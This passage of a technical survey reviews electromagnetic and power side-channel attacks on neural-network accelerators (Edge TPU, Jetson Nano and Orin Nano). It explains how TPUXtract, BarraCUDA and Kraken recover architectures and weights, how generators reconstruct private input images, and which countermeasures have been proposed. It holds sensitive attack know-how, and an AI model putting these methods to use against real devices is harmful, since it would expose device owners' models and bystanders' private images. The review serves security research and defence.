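Of the 18 networks, only MobileNet V1 is a simple chain in which each layer passes its output to the next. The others also have connections that skip layers, and these meet in either an add layer or a concatenate layer. An add layer sums two outputs number by number, as in the ResNets, and a concatenate layer joins two outputs into one larger block. Both kinds of layer leave a recognisable pattern in the trace, so TPUXtract can detect them with a fixed template.

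The pattern does not show where the two inputs come from. One is usually the output of the previous layer, but the other could come from any earlier layer. When Kurian and colleagues changed the source of the second input, the trace looked the same.

The researchers set weights to zero to find which earlier layer supplied an add layer's second input. In their example, an add layer follows layer 4, and its second input comes from layer 1, 2 or 3. They kept the weights and biases of layer 4 at zero while doing the same to each of the other three layers in turn. The add layer's signal became weaker when they zeroed layer 1, because both of the add layer's inputs were then zero, so they concluded that layer 1 supplied the second input.

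This requires an attacker who can change the victim's weights. Kurian and colleagues suggest fault injection or carefully chosen inputs, but leave both outside the paper's scope. The pulses that Bhasin and colleagues used on the NCS2 corrupted values without giving them this kind of control. An attacker who can edit the network's file could set the weights to zero, but could normally also copy the file and would then not need a side channel.

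The method may also give misleading results when one candidate feeds another. In a chain of layers 1, 2 and 3, setting layer 1 to zero also removes most of the variation from layers 2 and 3, so the signal might weaken even if its source is layer 3. The published example does not test this case.

Setting weights to zero did not work for concatenate layers, which appear in 13 of the 18 networks. These layers only move data, so the signal stayed the same. Kurian and colleagues therefore assume throughout the evaluation that the attacker correctly guesses the inputs of both add and concatenate layers. The 99.91% accuracy measures how well the attack recovers settings when the connections are correct.

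An attacker can often guess which layers feed an add layer, because both inputs must have the same size and most networks repeat the same kind of connection in every block. Kurian and colleagues also found that a wrong guess about these inputs does not change the trace of the following layer. But in networks such as Inception, several branches start from the same layer, so a new branch does not take its input from the layer the chip computed just before. The attacker needs to know which layer feeds each branch to build templates with the right input size, and Kurian and colleagues do not explain how to find this out.

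### What the attacker needs and gets

The attacker has to run thousands of their own networks on an Edge TPU, and needs a second Edge TPU if the victim's is locked. NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, quotes Kurian as saying the technique should work with another device of the same specification. The paper assumes that the attacker swaps the known and unknown networks on the same setup, and it reports no test across two boards. Differences between chips or in the probe's position could reduce the attack's accuracy, since it has to choose among thousands of similar templates.

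If templates from a second board work, the attacker can do the weeks of measurement elsewhere and needs the victim's device only long enough to open it and record a trace. Recording the trace was easier in the experiment than it would be on a finished product, because the board signalled the start of each inference through one of its pins. An attacker who cannot run software on the victim's device would have to recognise the start from the emissions alone.

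The attack recovers the architecture but not the weights, so it does not meet even the easiest of the four goals in the classification by Jagielski and colleagues. All 18 networks tested were public, so an attacker who recognised one could download its architecture. The attack would be more useful against a custom network, provided the search covers its layers.

The recovered architecture may also differ slightly from the one the developer designed. MobileNet V3 uses the hard-swish activation function, which Kurian and colleagues say the Edge TPU does not support. The version prepared for the chip seems to use ReLU6 instead, and they scored the attack against that version. The attacker recovers the network as it runs on the chip, as Treff did from the USB traffic of the NCS2.

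Some accounts suggest that the work recovered more than the layers' settings. NC State's press release quotes Aysu, one of the researchers, as saying that they recreated "the functional AI model, or a very close surrogate", but the paper doesn't include such a copy or report how often one would agree with the original. Keysight (2025), which supplied equipment for the experiment, describes extracting "model parameters", a term that normally means the weights. In Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything*, Kurian uses ChatGPT and its billions of parameters as an example of what a thief could gain. The experiment involved much smaller networks and recovered none of their parameters.

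TPUXtract recovers only the settings of the layers, not the training settings that engineers often also call "hyperparameters", such as the learning rate. The learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step, is not used during inference. It affects the signal only through the weights it helped to produce, so the attack cannot reveal it.

### Dummy operations and reordered layers

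Kurian and colleagues proposed several countermeasures but tested none of them. The simplest is to add dummy operations while the chip converts the input to 8-bit numbers. This would raise the signal above 80% of its maximum too early, so TPUXtract would look for the first layer in the wrong place. An attacker who noticed this could raise the threshold or search a longer part of the trace, so the protection would probably not last.

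Dummy operations at random points between layers would be harder to deal with, because they would move the later layers to a different position in every trace and could look like layers themselves. A short delay alone would not necessarily stop the attack, since sliding the templates along the trace is meant to find layers whose position is unknown. The attacker could also record several inferences and keep only the patterns that appear in all of them. The defence would probably work best if the dummy operations resembled real layers and varied each time, but they would then take more time and energy.

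The chip can randomly reorder only layers that don't depend on each other, such as those in different parallel branches of an Inception network. It has to compute the layers of a chain like MobileNet V1 in order.

The chip could also run unrelated operations alongside the network to make each layer's pattern less distinct. Boroumand and colleagues found that the chip averaged only 24% of its peak speed on 24 Google networks, so it has some unused capacity. However, the low speed was partly due to slow memory access, and extra operations that also need the memory would slow the network down. TPUXtract used only one trace, so an attacker could also take more and average out random noise of this kind.

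One remaining proposal is to combine the answers of several networks, which multiplies the computation needed for each inference. The other is to merge layers in the network's file so that they no longer match standard templates, which would require changes to the software libraries. Google's compiler is closed, so outside developers have limited control over the order of the chip's operations. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), covered in a later section on defences, proposes a protection that can be added to existing Edge TPUs.

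### Google's response and later attacks

Kurian and colleagues disclosed the vulnerability to Google. They thank six Google employees for feedback, and a Google research programme helped fund the project. According to Gizmodo, the researchers also worked with Google to determine how vulnerable its chips are. None of these accounts mentions a fix. A software update could change how the compiler arranges the work but could not stop the chip's emissions.

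Mehmet Sencan, a security researcher at the non-profit Atlas Computing, told Gizmodo that anyone who runs networks on physically insecure hardware should assume that an attacker can extract the architecture. This is sensible advice for developers, although TPUXtract demonstrates such an extraction on only one chip. Kurian expected the attack to be possible on smartphones too, but more difficult because their compact design makes the signals harder to measure.

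ModelSpy, a later attack on graphics processors, does not require a probe close to the chip. Researchers in South Korea, Singapore and China used it to recover layer settings from up to six metres away, according to Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026). Graphics processors generally use far more power than the Edge TPU's two watts, so the attack may not work from as far away on an Edge TPU.

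In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used electromagnetic emissions from the Edge TPU to recover the network's input instead of its architecture. This attack threatens the privacy of people whose images a device processes, even when the network is public.

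## Reconstructing the input image from the Google Edge TPU

The attack by Pankner and colleagues recovers inputs, so it targets the user's data instead of the network. In their abstract, published in April 2026, they report reconstructing images that the Edge TPU had processed with different architectures. The abstract doesn't name the architectures or data sets, and it doesn't give the number of traces or any measure of how closely the reconstructions matched the originals. It therefore supports the claim that input images can leak from this chip, but it doesn't show how much of an image leaks.

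Three of the four researchers had already developed a similar attack on FPGAs, called Power2Picture. One of them, Meyers, describes its method and results in detail in the dissertation *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (2026).

### Why a trace depends on the image

If the chip stores black pixels as zeros, their products with the weights are also zero, so fewer transistors switch than for bright pixels. The signal therefore changes as the convolution kernel moves across the image.

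Earlier attacks used this effect directly. Wei and colleagues, as summarised by Meyers, separated an object from its background by checking whether power use exceeded a threshold, and estimated individual pixel values with templates. Moini and colleagues recovered recognisable images from a binarised network using voltage sensors on the same FPGA. Méndez Real's *Security of Embedded AI* describes a 2023 attack that used a magnetic probe to pick up images as they crossed the internal bus of a chip combining a processor with an FPGA.

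The input image probably affects an Edge TPU's trace less than the layer settings that TPUXtract recovered. An attacker who wants the image can compensate by running the same network for every measurement. The layer settings then affect every trace in the same way, so the remaining differences come from the images and from noise.

### From known images to a generator

The attacker first runs the network on their own device, feeds it known images and records a trace for each one. They then train a second network, the generator, to turn each trace back into its image. During the attack, they record a trace while the victim's device processes an unknown image, and pass the trace to the generator. Pankner and colleagues also describe combining reference measurements with a generative network, but their abstract gives no details of the generator.

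Meyers and colleagues based the generator in Power2Picture on a type of network that makes realistic images from random numbers, but theirs takes a trace as input. Two layers of 128 neurons process the trace, and a third produces 12,544 numbers, which form a 7×7 grid with 256 channels. Three further layers enlarge the grid to 14×14 and then to 28×28, the size of the victim's image.

Training requires a loss function, which measures how far the generator's image is from the real one. Pankner and colleagues designed a special loss for the Edge TPU but do not define it in the abstract. For Power2Picture, the loss for a generated image *g* and an original *o* is

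*L* = MSE(*g*, *o*) + MSE(∂*g*/∂*x*, ∂*o*/∂*x*) + MSE(∂*g*/∂*y*, ∂*o*/∂*y*)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. The first term compares pixel brightness. The other two compare how brightness changes from one pixel to the next, horizontally and vertically, and so penalise missing or blurred edges.

Suppose a row of the original image has the brightness values 0, 0, 10 and 10, and two reconstructions of it are 2, 2, 12, 12 and 2, 2, 8, 8. Every pixel is off by 2 in both, so the first term of the loss is 4 for each. The first reconstruction keeps the original step of 10 at the edge, so its total loss stays at 4. In the second, the step is only 6. The squared error of 16 averages 5.3 over the three steps between neighbouring pixels, which brings the total loss to 9.3. Meyers reports that the two edge terms improved the reconstructions significantly, but gives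 no figures for the generator without them.

### What Power2Picture recovered

Meyers and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small image classifier, on two FPGA boards. They used images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes). Each set has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Even at one image per second, recording a trace for every training image in one set would take less than 17 hours.

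The main measure of success was recognition accuracy, which is how often the victim's classifier assigns a reconstruction to the correct class. Another was the mean structural similarity index (MSSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas in two images and is 1 when the images are identical. In every row of the table except the last, the attacker trained the generator on one board and attacked another.

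| Images | Board | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on reconstructions | MSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | PYNQ-Z1, 25 °C | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.62 |
| Digits | PYNQ-Z1, 70 °C | 98.7% | 94.2% | 0.57 |
| Digits | PYNQ-Z1, victim with different weights | 98.9% | 92.9% | 0.57 |
| Clothes | PYNQ-Z1, 25 °C | 88.0% | 65.0% | 0.38 |
| Digits | ZCU104, second board | 98.9% | 49.8% | 0.49 |
| Digits | ZCU104, same board | 98.9% | 67.2% | 0.60 |

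A change in temperature had little effect on the attack, and it still worked after the victim had retrained the network. An attacker who knows only the architecture may therefore be able to recover inputs, at least when the network is small.

Switching boards lowered accuracy much more on the ZCU104, a larger board, from 67.2% when the attacker trained the generator on the victim's own board to 49.8% with a second one. Pankner and colleagues do not state in their abstract whether they trained and tested on different Edge TPUs. If they used only one, an attacker might need access to the victim's device twice, first to record traces of known images and later to record traces of private ones. They also do not state there whether one generator worked for all the architectures or each needed its own.

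The choice of measure can change how successful an attack appears. The MSSIM was higher for the ZCU104 attacked on the same board (0.60) than for the PYNQ-Z1 at 70 °C (0.57), although the classifier failed to recognise about a third of the ZCU104 digits and only 6% of the PYNQ-Z1 digits. Meyers compares the best result, 0.62, with about 0.69 for a compressed photograph. This comparison favours the attack, because most of an MNIST image is black and areas black in both images count as a perfect match.

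A third measure, the pixel-level distance, is even harder to interpret. The formula in the dissertation gives the average difference in brightness per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The reported values are 28 to 34 for digits and 77 to 82 for clothes. An all-black image would score about 33 for digits and 73 for clothes, which are the average brightnesses of the two data sets. Since the classifier recognised most of the reconstructions, the researchers may have calculated the distance differently from the printed formula.

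### How much comes from the trace?

The probe records many multiplications as one sum, so different images can cause almost the same signal. A generator therefore has to learn what typical images look like as well as how images affect the signal.

Suppose one point in a trace reveals only that two neighbouring pixels add up to 10. They could be 5 and 5, or 10 and 0. If neighbouring pixels were nearly always equal in the training images, the generator will return 5 and 5. This is usually right, but if the victim's pixels were 10 and 0, the reconstructed image will be wrong but still look plausible.

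With the Power2Picture loss, the best output for a given trace is the average of all the images that could have produced it, weighted by how common they are. If the traces contained no information, the generator would return the same grey blur every time, and if they revealed only the class, it would return an average 7 for every 7. A classifier might well recognise that average as a 7, so high recognition accuracy doesn't prove that the attacker has recovered anything specific to the victim's image.

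The problem is more serious for faces. A generator trained only on faces can produce a face from any trace, including one that contains nothing but noise. Other types of generator can produce sharp images where this one would return a blur, which makes the result more convincing but no more accurate. In *Talking Traces*, Reibold, Meyers and Tahoori (2026) used a generator to recover speech from an FPGA and then a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to improve the result. A person could often recognise the spoken word. The diffusion model can make a word clearer, but it can't add information about the recording that the generator didn't recover.

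Swapping the traces would show how much they contribute to the reconstructions. The researchers would give the trained generator the trace of a different image from the same class, then compare the output with the original image. Suppose reconstructions of 7s have an average similarity of 0.60 to their originals. If the similarity is still 0.59 after the swap, the generator has recovered little beyond the class, but if it falls to 0.35, the traces contain a good deal of information about the individual image. The researchers could also place each original among 99 other images of the same class and count how often the reconstruction resembles the original most, which would happen 1% of the time by random guessing.

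Pankner and colleagues mention no such control in their abstract, and Meyers reports none for Power2Picture. Some indirect evidence suggests that the FPGA traces contained more than the class. Meyers says the reconstructed 4s that the classifier failed to recognise still looked close to their originals. A generator that had recovered only the class would have produced the same 4 each time. The classifier's mistakes with reconstructed clothes were also mostly between similar shapes. Compared with the original images, the share of trousers it labelled as dresses rose by 19.6 percentage points, and the share of pullovers it labelled as shirts rose by 14.8. The traces seem to have conveyed the outline of a garment better than its details.

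These results may not apply to the Edge TPU. The FPGA networks were small, and the attackers placed five voltage sensors on the same chip, while Pankner and colleagues had to measure a closed commercial chip from outside. A 28×28 greyscale image also contains only 784 numbers, compared with 150,528 in a 224×224 colour photograph. The generator may have to fill in more detail from its training when the image is larger.

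### Faces, scans and partial information

Pankner and colleagues give biometric features and medical images as examples of sensitive data on edge devices, though the abstract doesn't show that they reconstructed either. The MIT AI Hardware Program points to home security systems, which process many images of passers-by who did not buy the device and may not know it is there. Keeping the network secret would do little to protect them, and a public network makes the attack easier because the attacker can install the same network on another chip.

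Overall likeness can be misleading, as it can be with medical scans. Most brain scans look broadly alike, so a generator trained on them could produce a convincing scan without recovering the patient's tumour. Meyers cites an attack that recovered magnetic resonance images from noisy power measurements of a different kind of accelerator. To judge the harm from such an attack, researchers would have to check whether the medically important details came from the patient's own scan.

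An incomplete reconstruction can still be harmful. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) argues that attackers often don't need the exact input, because a private attribute of it may be enough. Its attack, ScaAR, predicts attributes of a network's input and output directly from electromagnetic emissions. For a medical device, such an attribute might be the presence of a disease, so a trace that reveals only the class could expose a patient's diagnosis even if the reconstructed scan were mostly invented.

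Side-channel attacks can also expose text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on language models running in the program llama.cpp on an ordinary processor, not an accelerator such as the Edge TPU. The signal depended on which token (a word or part of a word) the model was producing. One version of the attack was limited to tokens that the attacker had measured beforehand. Another reconstructed the model's internal representation and could predict tokens missing from those measurements. The researchers also used this representation to recover information about the meaning of the user's prompt.

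To recover private images with any of these attacks, the attacker has to record emissions while the device is processing them, for example by hiding a probe inside the casing. A thief who takes a camera home can still measure its network, but can't capture a trace of an image it processed the day before. A service technician could get the necessary access, and so could the owner of a device designed to keep its images even from the owner, such as a counter that reports how many people pass and stores no pictures.

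An attacker with that much access may find it easier to record the image on its way from the camera to the chip. The side channel becomes more useful if the manufacturer encrypts that connection or seals the camera and accelerator in one module, because the chip must still process the image and its emissions depend on what it processes.

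## Architecture and weights from Nvidia's Jetson Nano

Nvidia's Jetson Nano is a small computer that runs neural networks on its own graphics processor (GPU) instead of a separate accelerator. *Model compression as constrained optimization, with application to neural nets. Part V* (2021) says the board has a four-core CPU and a 128-core GPU, needs only 10 watts and runs Ubuntu Linux. Researchers have recovered individual weights from the first two layers of an image classifier on this board, which is more than anyone has shown in detail for the NCS2 or the Edge TPU, but they have not rebuilt a complete network.

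Unlike the other two chips, the Jetson's GPU can be programmed by anyone, using Nvidia's CUDA software. CUDA's documentation explains how the GPU divides up work. TensorRT, the Nvidia software that prepares a trained network for the GPU, is closed, but another Nvidia tool turns its output into readable instructions. An attacker can therefore learn the order in which the GPU multiplies and adds.

A GPU runs many copies of the same short program at once. Each copy is a thread, and the GPU handles threads in groups of 32, called warps. The Jetson Nano's GPU has four processing units with 32 cores each, so up to 128 threads can calculate at the same time.

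### Layers, neurons and activation functions

In *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021) tried to recover the structure of a small network from the Jetson Nano's electromagnetic emissions. The network ran in PyTorch and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. It had two convolutional layers, with 6 and 16 filters, followed by four fully connected layers.

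Each convolution appeared in the trace as a burst of activity, followed by a smaller burst for the pooling layer. Each fully connected layer appeared as a single peak. When Chmielewski and Weissbart added one and then two more fully connected layers, the extra peaks were easy to see. The people reading the traces knew which network was running, as with Treff's traces of the NCS2.

The number of neurons was harder to determine. Chmielewski and Weissbart varied the first fully connected layer from 30 to 100 neurons and averaged 50 measurements for each size. The running time rose roughly linearly with the number of neurons, but they could not detect a difference of one neuron. If each pooling layer halves the height and width of its input, the first fully connected layer receives 400 numbers, so another neuron adds 400 multiplications. On the GPU's 128 cores these take about three clock cycles,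 or 3.5 nanoseconds at 900 MHz, which is hard to detect when the operating system often interrupts the computation. Chmielewski and Weissbart describe the error in their estimates as relatively low but give no figure.

They also timed four activation functions after the first convolution, which outputs 4,704 numbers. The table gives the times in microseconds over 50 runs.

| Activation function | Shortest | Average | Longest |
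|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 33 | 33.5 | 34 |
| Tanh | 34 | 36.0 | 37 |
| Sigmoid | 41 | 43.3 | 46 |
| Softmax | 123 | 124.5 | 127 |

The averages differ clearly, but a single run of 34 microseconds could be either ReLU or tanh. Tanh took 7% longer than ReLU here, compared with about 30 times as long on the microcontrollers in CSI NN. The times depend on how many numbers the function processes, so the attacker has to know the size of the layer first. These times probably don't apply to networks prepared with TensorRT, because TensorRT calculates a ReLU as part of the convolution before it.

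Chmielewski and Weissbart left recovery of the weights and the hyperparameters of the convolutions to later work. They expected weights to be hard to recover because of noise, because they did not know how the GPU performs multiplications, and because it performs many at once.

### Choosing among 15 architectures

In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Chmielewski, Weissbart and three colleagues moved on to networks of practical size. Their attacker knows that the victim's board runs one of 15 public image classifiers: seven EfficientNets, four MobileNets, three DenseNets and NASNet-Mobile. The smallest has 2.5 million weights and the largest has 43.3 million.

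The emissions helped distinguish models with similar running times. NASNet-Mobile takes about as long as EfficientNet-B4, but its signal often drops almost to zero. The three DenseNets produce very similar emission patterns but differ in running time.

The researchers automated the comparison with a small convolutional network that identifies the architecture from a single trace, so the attacker needs only one trace from the victim. They gave each of the 15 architectures eight sets of random weights, five for training and three for testing. They trained the classifier on 10,500 traces and used another 4,500 to monitor its progress. It correctly identified the architecture for 99% of the 900 test traces.

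The experimental conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers used the same board for training and testing, and all the networks processed 32×32 images. They also ran the GPU at 76 MHz, less than a tenth of its 920 MHz maximum. An attacker can't expect a finished product to run that slowly. The attacker could record new training traces at the product's own clock rate, but the paper doesn't test whether the classifier would do as well on them.

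If the victim runs a network outside the set of 15, the attack fails in the same way as the NCS2 timing attack, because the classifier can only return a name from that set. The paper suggests extending the set and warns that the attack is specific to one GPU and one version of TensorRT.

The paper also outlines a method that does not need the list. The attacker runs shortened versions of a network, adding one layer at a time, and notes which part of the trace each layer produces. The researchers tried this on a network with three fully connected layers of 32 neurons, where removing a layer or a ReLU visibly changed the end of the trace. They already knew this network, so they showed how to find layer boundaries but did not recover an unknown architecture. TPUXtract later used a similar layer-by-layer procedure on the Edge TPU.

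Different weights barely changed the traces. This makes an architecture easier to recognise, because the attacker can train the classifier without the victim's weights, but the traces carry only a very weak signal about the weights themselves.

### The running totals in a convolution

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) targets this weak signal. The paper first appeared in December 2023 and was later published at USENIX Security, a peer-reviewed conference (Horvath and colleagues, 2025). It assumes an attacker who already knows the architecture, has a second board of the same type and can record the victim's emissions for many known inputs.

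The GPU can't calculate the result of a convolution in one step. It multiplies one input by one weight, adds the product to a running total, and continues with the next pair:

*s*<sub>j</sub> = *s*<sub>j−1</sub> + *w*<sub>j</sub> · *x*<sub>j</sub>

If the attacker knows the previous total *s*<sub>j−1</sub> and the input *x*<sub>j</sub>, the only unknown in the new total *s*<sub>j</sub> is the weight *w*<sub>j</sub>. They can find *w*<sub>j</sub> by correlation analysis, then calculate *s*<sub>j</sub> and use it to find the next weight.

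Suppose a kernel has the weights 2, −1 and 3, and the inputs are 4, 5 and 1. The running totals are 8, 3 and 6. An attacker who has already found the first weight knows the total was 8 (1000) before the second step. The correct guess of −1 for the second weight gives a new total of 3 (0011), which differs from 8 in three bits. A wrong guess of 1 gives 13 (1101), which differs in only two. Horvath and colleagues found they could predict the signal from either the number of bits that change or the number of 1s in the new total.

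Because the running totals leak, the attacker can guess one weight at a time, which keeps the search small. Horvath and colleagues limited their guesses to weights between −5 and 5, which leaves 35,330 possible values in the 16-bit format. A 3×3 kernel therefore takes about 318,000 guesses. If only the final result leaked, the attacker would have to guess all nine weights together, from more than 10<sup>40</sup> combinations.

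### Finding one weight among parallel threads

Before attacking the victim, Horvath and colleagues had to find out which totals the GPU calculates and when. They read the instructions that TensorRT had produced and found that one instruction multiplies two pairs of 16-bit numbers and adds each product to a separate total, so an attacker who assumed a single total would have predicted the wrong signal.

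To find the moment when a particular weight affects the emissions, they recorded two groups of traces on a board whose weights they could set. In one group the weight was always the same, and in the other it changed randomly from trace to trace. The inputs were the same in both groups, and all other weights stayed fixed. At each point in the trace they compared the two groups with Welch's *t*-test:

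*t* = (*x̄*<sub>1</sub> − *x̄*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*v*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *x̄* is the average signal in a group, *v* is its variance and *n* is the number of traces. A value of *t* far from zero means the weight probably affects the signal at that point. Horvath and colleagues used the customary threshold of 4.5. For the first weight of the first layer, 30,000 traces were enough for *t* to exceed it.

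The threshold of 4.5 is not very strict for traces this long. The recording of the first layer has 400,000 samples, and if these were independent, about three would exceed the threshold by chance. Horvath and colleagues therefore confirmed the result for a few weights by checking that the correct value also correlated with the signal. The biases stood out much more clearly than the weights.

The test shows when to look, but other threads are calculating at the same time. The attack predicts the signal of a single thread and treats the rest as noise. Horvath and colleagues reduced that noise by recording more traces and aligning them at the relevant moment, which could shift because the GPU's clock was unstable and the order of the warps could vary.

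### What BarraCUDA recovered

Horvath and colleagues attacked a modified EfficientNet-B0 on the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. Both GPUs ran at their full clock rate, unlike in the architecture attack.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cores | 128 | 1,024 |
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating-point | 8-bit integer |
| Convolutions attacked | First two | First |
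| Parameters reported as recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Biases | Recovered | Not recovered |
| Most traces needed for a parameter | 20 million | 3 million |
| Recording time | 10 days | 1 day |

The standard EfficientNet-B0 has 5.3 million weights, so the attack recovered at most about 0.18% of the network on the Jetson Nano and 0.006% on the Orin Nano. Aligning the traces took another one to two days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano. Because the inputs are random, the attacker can use the same recording for every weight in these layers and repeat only the analysis.

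The reported number, 9,564, probably counts every parameter in the two layers. Two ordinary convolutions with 32 kernels of size 3×3 each, applied to a greyscale image, have 9,504 weights and 64 biases, or 9,568 parameters in total. But Horvath and colleagues describe the experiment as an attempt to extract "a kernel" from these layers, and they show results only for individual weights and biases. At their rate of six minutes per weight, recovering all 9,564 would take one graphics card about 40 days. This is feasible, especially with several cards, but they do not state that they did it or report what share of weights they recovered correctly. The 316 reported for the Orin Nano is also odd, because the first layer would have only 288 weights and the attack recovered no biases there.

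BarraCUDA shows that weights leak from these GPUs and that an attacker can read them one at a time. It does not reach any of the four grades of copying, because Horvath and colleagues did not build a working copy. They filled the network with random weights instead of training it, so a copy would have had no accuracy to match, and they report neither a relative accuracy drop nor fidelity.

### Deeper layers and 8-bit weights

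In principle, the attacker can continue recovering the 16-bit weights layer by layer, as in CSI NN. Horvath and colleagues argue that deeper layers should not need more traces, but they tested only two layers. An undetected error in an early layer would also give the attacker wrong inputs for every layer that depends on it.

Eight-bit weights are easier to guess individually because each has only 256 possible values, but the way the GPU combines them makes them harder to recover in deeper layers. One instruction multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds all four products to the total at once, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, with 256<sup>4</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations. This didn't matter in the first layer of the test network because a greyscale image has only one channel and the GPU filled the other three places with zeros.

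An attacker who chooses the inputs can create the same situation elsewhere by setting three of every four inputs to zero. Horvath and colleagues tried this on a separate network with a single fully connected layer of 512 neurons and 784 inputs. The attack succeeded with about 300,000 traces on average, the same as for the convolution. All the neurons receive the same inputs, so the attacker can reuse the same traces for each one.

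For deeper layers, Horvath and colleagues proposed, but did not test, recording random inputs and keeping only the traces in which the right three values happen to be zero. ReLU makes zeros common. If half the values were zero, independently of one another, one trace in eight would be usable, and 300,000 usable traces would require 2.4 million recordings.

The 8-bit network's biases are 32-bit numbers, so each has about 4.3 billion possible values, too many for the researchers' computers. This could matter a great deal for a copy, since wrong biases probably ruined one of the copied GoogleNets in the simulation by Jap and colleagues.

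### The price of a complete network

Horvath and colleagues write that they lacked the computing resources to extract a full network, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough. In a talk on the attack, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) estimated that extracting a network with 5 million weights would cost $50,000 to $60,000, based on five minutes of graphics card time per weight.

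That adds up to about 417,000 hours on one card, at roughly 13 cents an hour. According to the talk, Tesla's 48 Autopilot networks take 70,000 GPU hours to train, so stealing one small image classifier would take about six times as much computing time as training all 48, though the cards may not be comparable. The talk's figure for Tesla's training is $3.5 million, or $50 an hour, so the theft looks far cheaper relative to that training in dollars than in computing time.

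The attack makes more sense when the attacker can't get the training data, or when only a small part of the network is secret. If a company takes a public EfficientNet-B0 and retrains only its last layer to recognise ten kinds of object, the secret part has 12,800 weights. The attacker can download the other layers and use them to calculate the inputs to the last one. At six minutes per weight, the analysis would take one card about 53 days, and ten cards less than a week. No one has published an attempt at this on a Jetson.

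### More traces than parallelism alone explains

Recovering some of the Jetson Nano's weights and biases took up to 20 million traces, about 390 times the estimate from the rule that *N* multipliers working at once require about *N* times as many traces. Each of the Nano's 128 cores can multiply two pairs of 16-bit numbers at a time, so *N* is 256. CSI NN used 200 traces per weight, so the estimate for the Nano is 51,200, which would have made it a fairly easy target.

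Noise accounts for part of the difference. In the graphs from Horvath and colleagues' talk, the correct guess reached a correlation of only about 0.01 to 0.02, whereas 256 equal signals without noise would give 0.0625. At a correlation of 0.015, the variance of the total signal is about 4,400 times that of the signal from one multiplier. Measurement noise and poor alignment therefore seem to matter much more than the other 255 multiplications. Including noise and poor alignment raises the estimate to about 890,000 traces.

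The rest probably comes from the large number of similar guesses. One of the recovered weights was 0.8223, and the neighbouring values in the 16-bit format are only 0.0005 away. These neighbours produce almost the same running totals as the correct weight, so the attacker needs many more traces to rule them out than to rule out an unrelated value.

The results on the Orin Nano fit the rule better. For a single image, the GPU ran the first convolution with 512 threads, each with one nonzero product. With *N* at 512, the estimate is 102,400 traces, about a third of the 300,000 that Horvath and colleagues needed on average. When they had the GPU process 16 images together, the number of threads increased to 7,232, but the number of traces needed rose only to 500,000, because the GPU has 1,024 cores and the remaining threads have to run later. The number of traces depends on how many multiplications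 happen at the same moment rather than on how many the whole layer contains.

### Why the attempts on the NCS2 stopped earlier

Horvath and colleagues read the GPU's instructions and then tested when each weight affected the emissions. This let them find the signals of single operations, which Treff and colleagues had not managed on the NCS2. The same test would be possible on an NCS2, because an attacker can load networks with chosen weights onto it. But the result is much harder to use without knowing which products the chip adds together, and in what order.

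Horvath and colleagues also had better equipment. They needed at least 5 billion samples a second to see any sign of the weights, and they recorded 10 billion. Treff's oscilloscope took only 100 million.

The number of traces alone does not explain the difference, since Chatterjee averaged about a million from the NCS2, more than were needed to recover a typical weight from the Orin Nano. The two possible outputs of a neuron in Chatterjee's binarised network may have differed by only one bit. The running totals in a Jetson, by contrast, take many values, so their signal varies more and gives more information about the weight.

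Horvath and colleagues tested their method only on Nvidia hardware. They expect it to work on other chips once someone has worked out how those chips do their arithmetic, but the existing results don't show whether the NCS2 is safe or whether the method would work on it.

### Tensor Cores and attacks from a distance

BarraCUDA attacked code that runs on the GPU's general-purpose cores. Newer Nvidia GPUs, including the Orin Nano's, also have Tensor Cores, circuits built to multiply matrices that perform more operations at once than the general-purpose cores. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered weights from Tensor Cores too, in an attack on a small network with two convolutions of 32 kernels each.

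BarraCUDA predicts the signal of one thread and treats the others as noise, although many of them use the same weight with different inputs. *Kraken* predicts the combined signal of all the threads in a warp. If 32 threads share a weight and their signals are independent, the correlation for a correct guess rises from 1/√*N* to √(32/*N*), so in the ideal case the attack needs only 1/32 as many traces.

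*Kraken* also exploits the way a convolution applies each weight at many positions in the image. Each position produces another running total that depends on the same weight, so one trace gives the attacker many pieces of evidence about it. Horvath and colleagues point out that this applies to neural networks on any hardware, not just GPUs.

They also picked up emissions from an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, while it ran a language model a metre away behind glass. They describe this part of the work as exploratory and the attack on the weights as a proof of concept. As with ModelSpy, the range may be shorter for a low-power edge device.

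### Starting the total from the bias

Horvath and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia, which acknowledged them and advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access. This advice is little help to a company that sells cameras or drones, because its customers have physical access to the devices.

One countermeasure in the BarraCUDA paper is a small change to the code. The GPU normally starts each running total at zero and adds the bias at the end. If it started from the bias instead, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together. With 35,330 possible values for each, there are about 1.2 billion combinations. At the speed of the original attack, one graphics card would need about 147 days for the first step of each kernel instead of six minutes. After that, the other weights would be as easy to find as before. The change should add almost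 no running time, but Horvath and colleagues did not test it. It does not work for TensorRT's 8-bit networks, where the bias and the running total have different number formats.

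## Accelerators with open or encrypted designs: NVDLA and the AMD-Xilinx DPU

Nvidia has published the complete design of NVDLA, its neural-network accelerator, so anyone can study the circuits or load them onto an FPGA. Xilinx, an FPGA manufacturer that AMD bought in 2022, encrypts the design of its Deep Learning Processor Unit (DPU), so customers can load it onto an FPGA but can't read how it works. Researchers have recovered network weights from the DPU despite the encryption, while Gupta and colleagues recovered only the network architecture from NVDLA.

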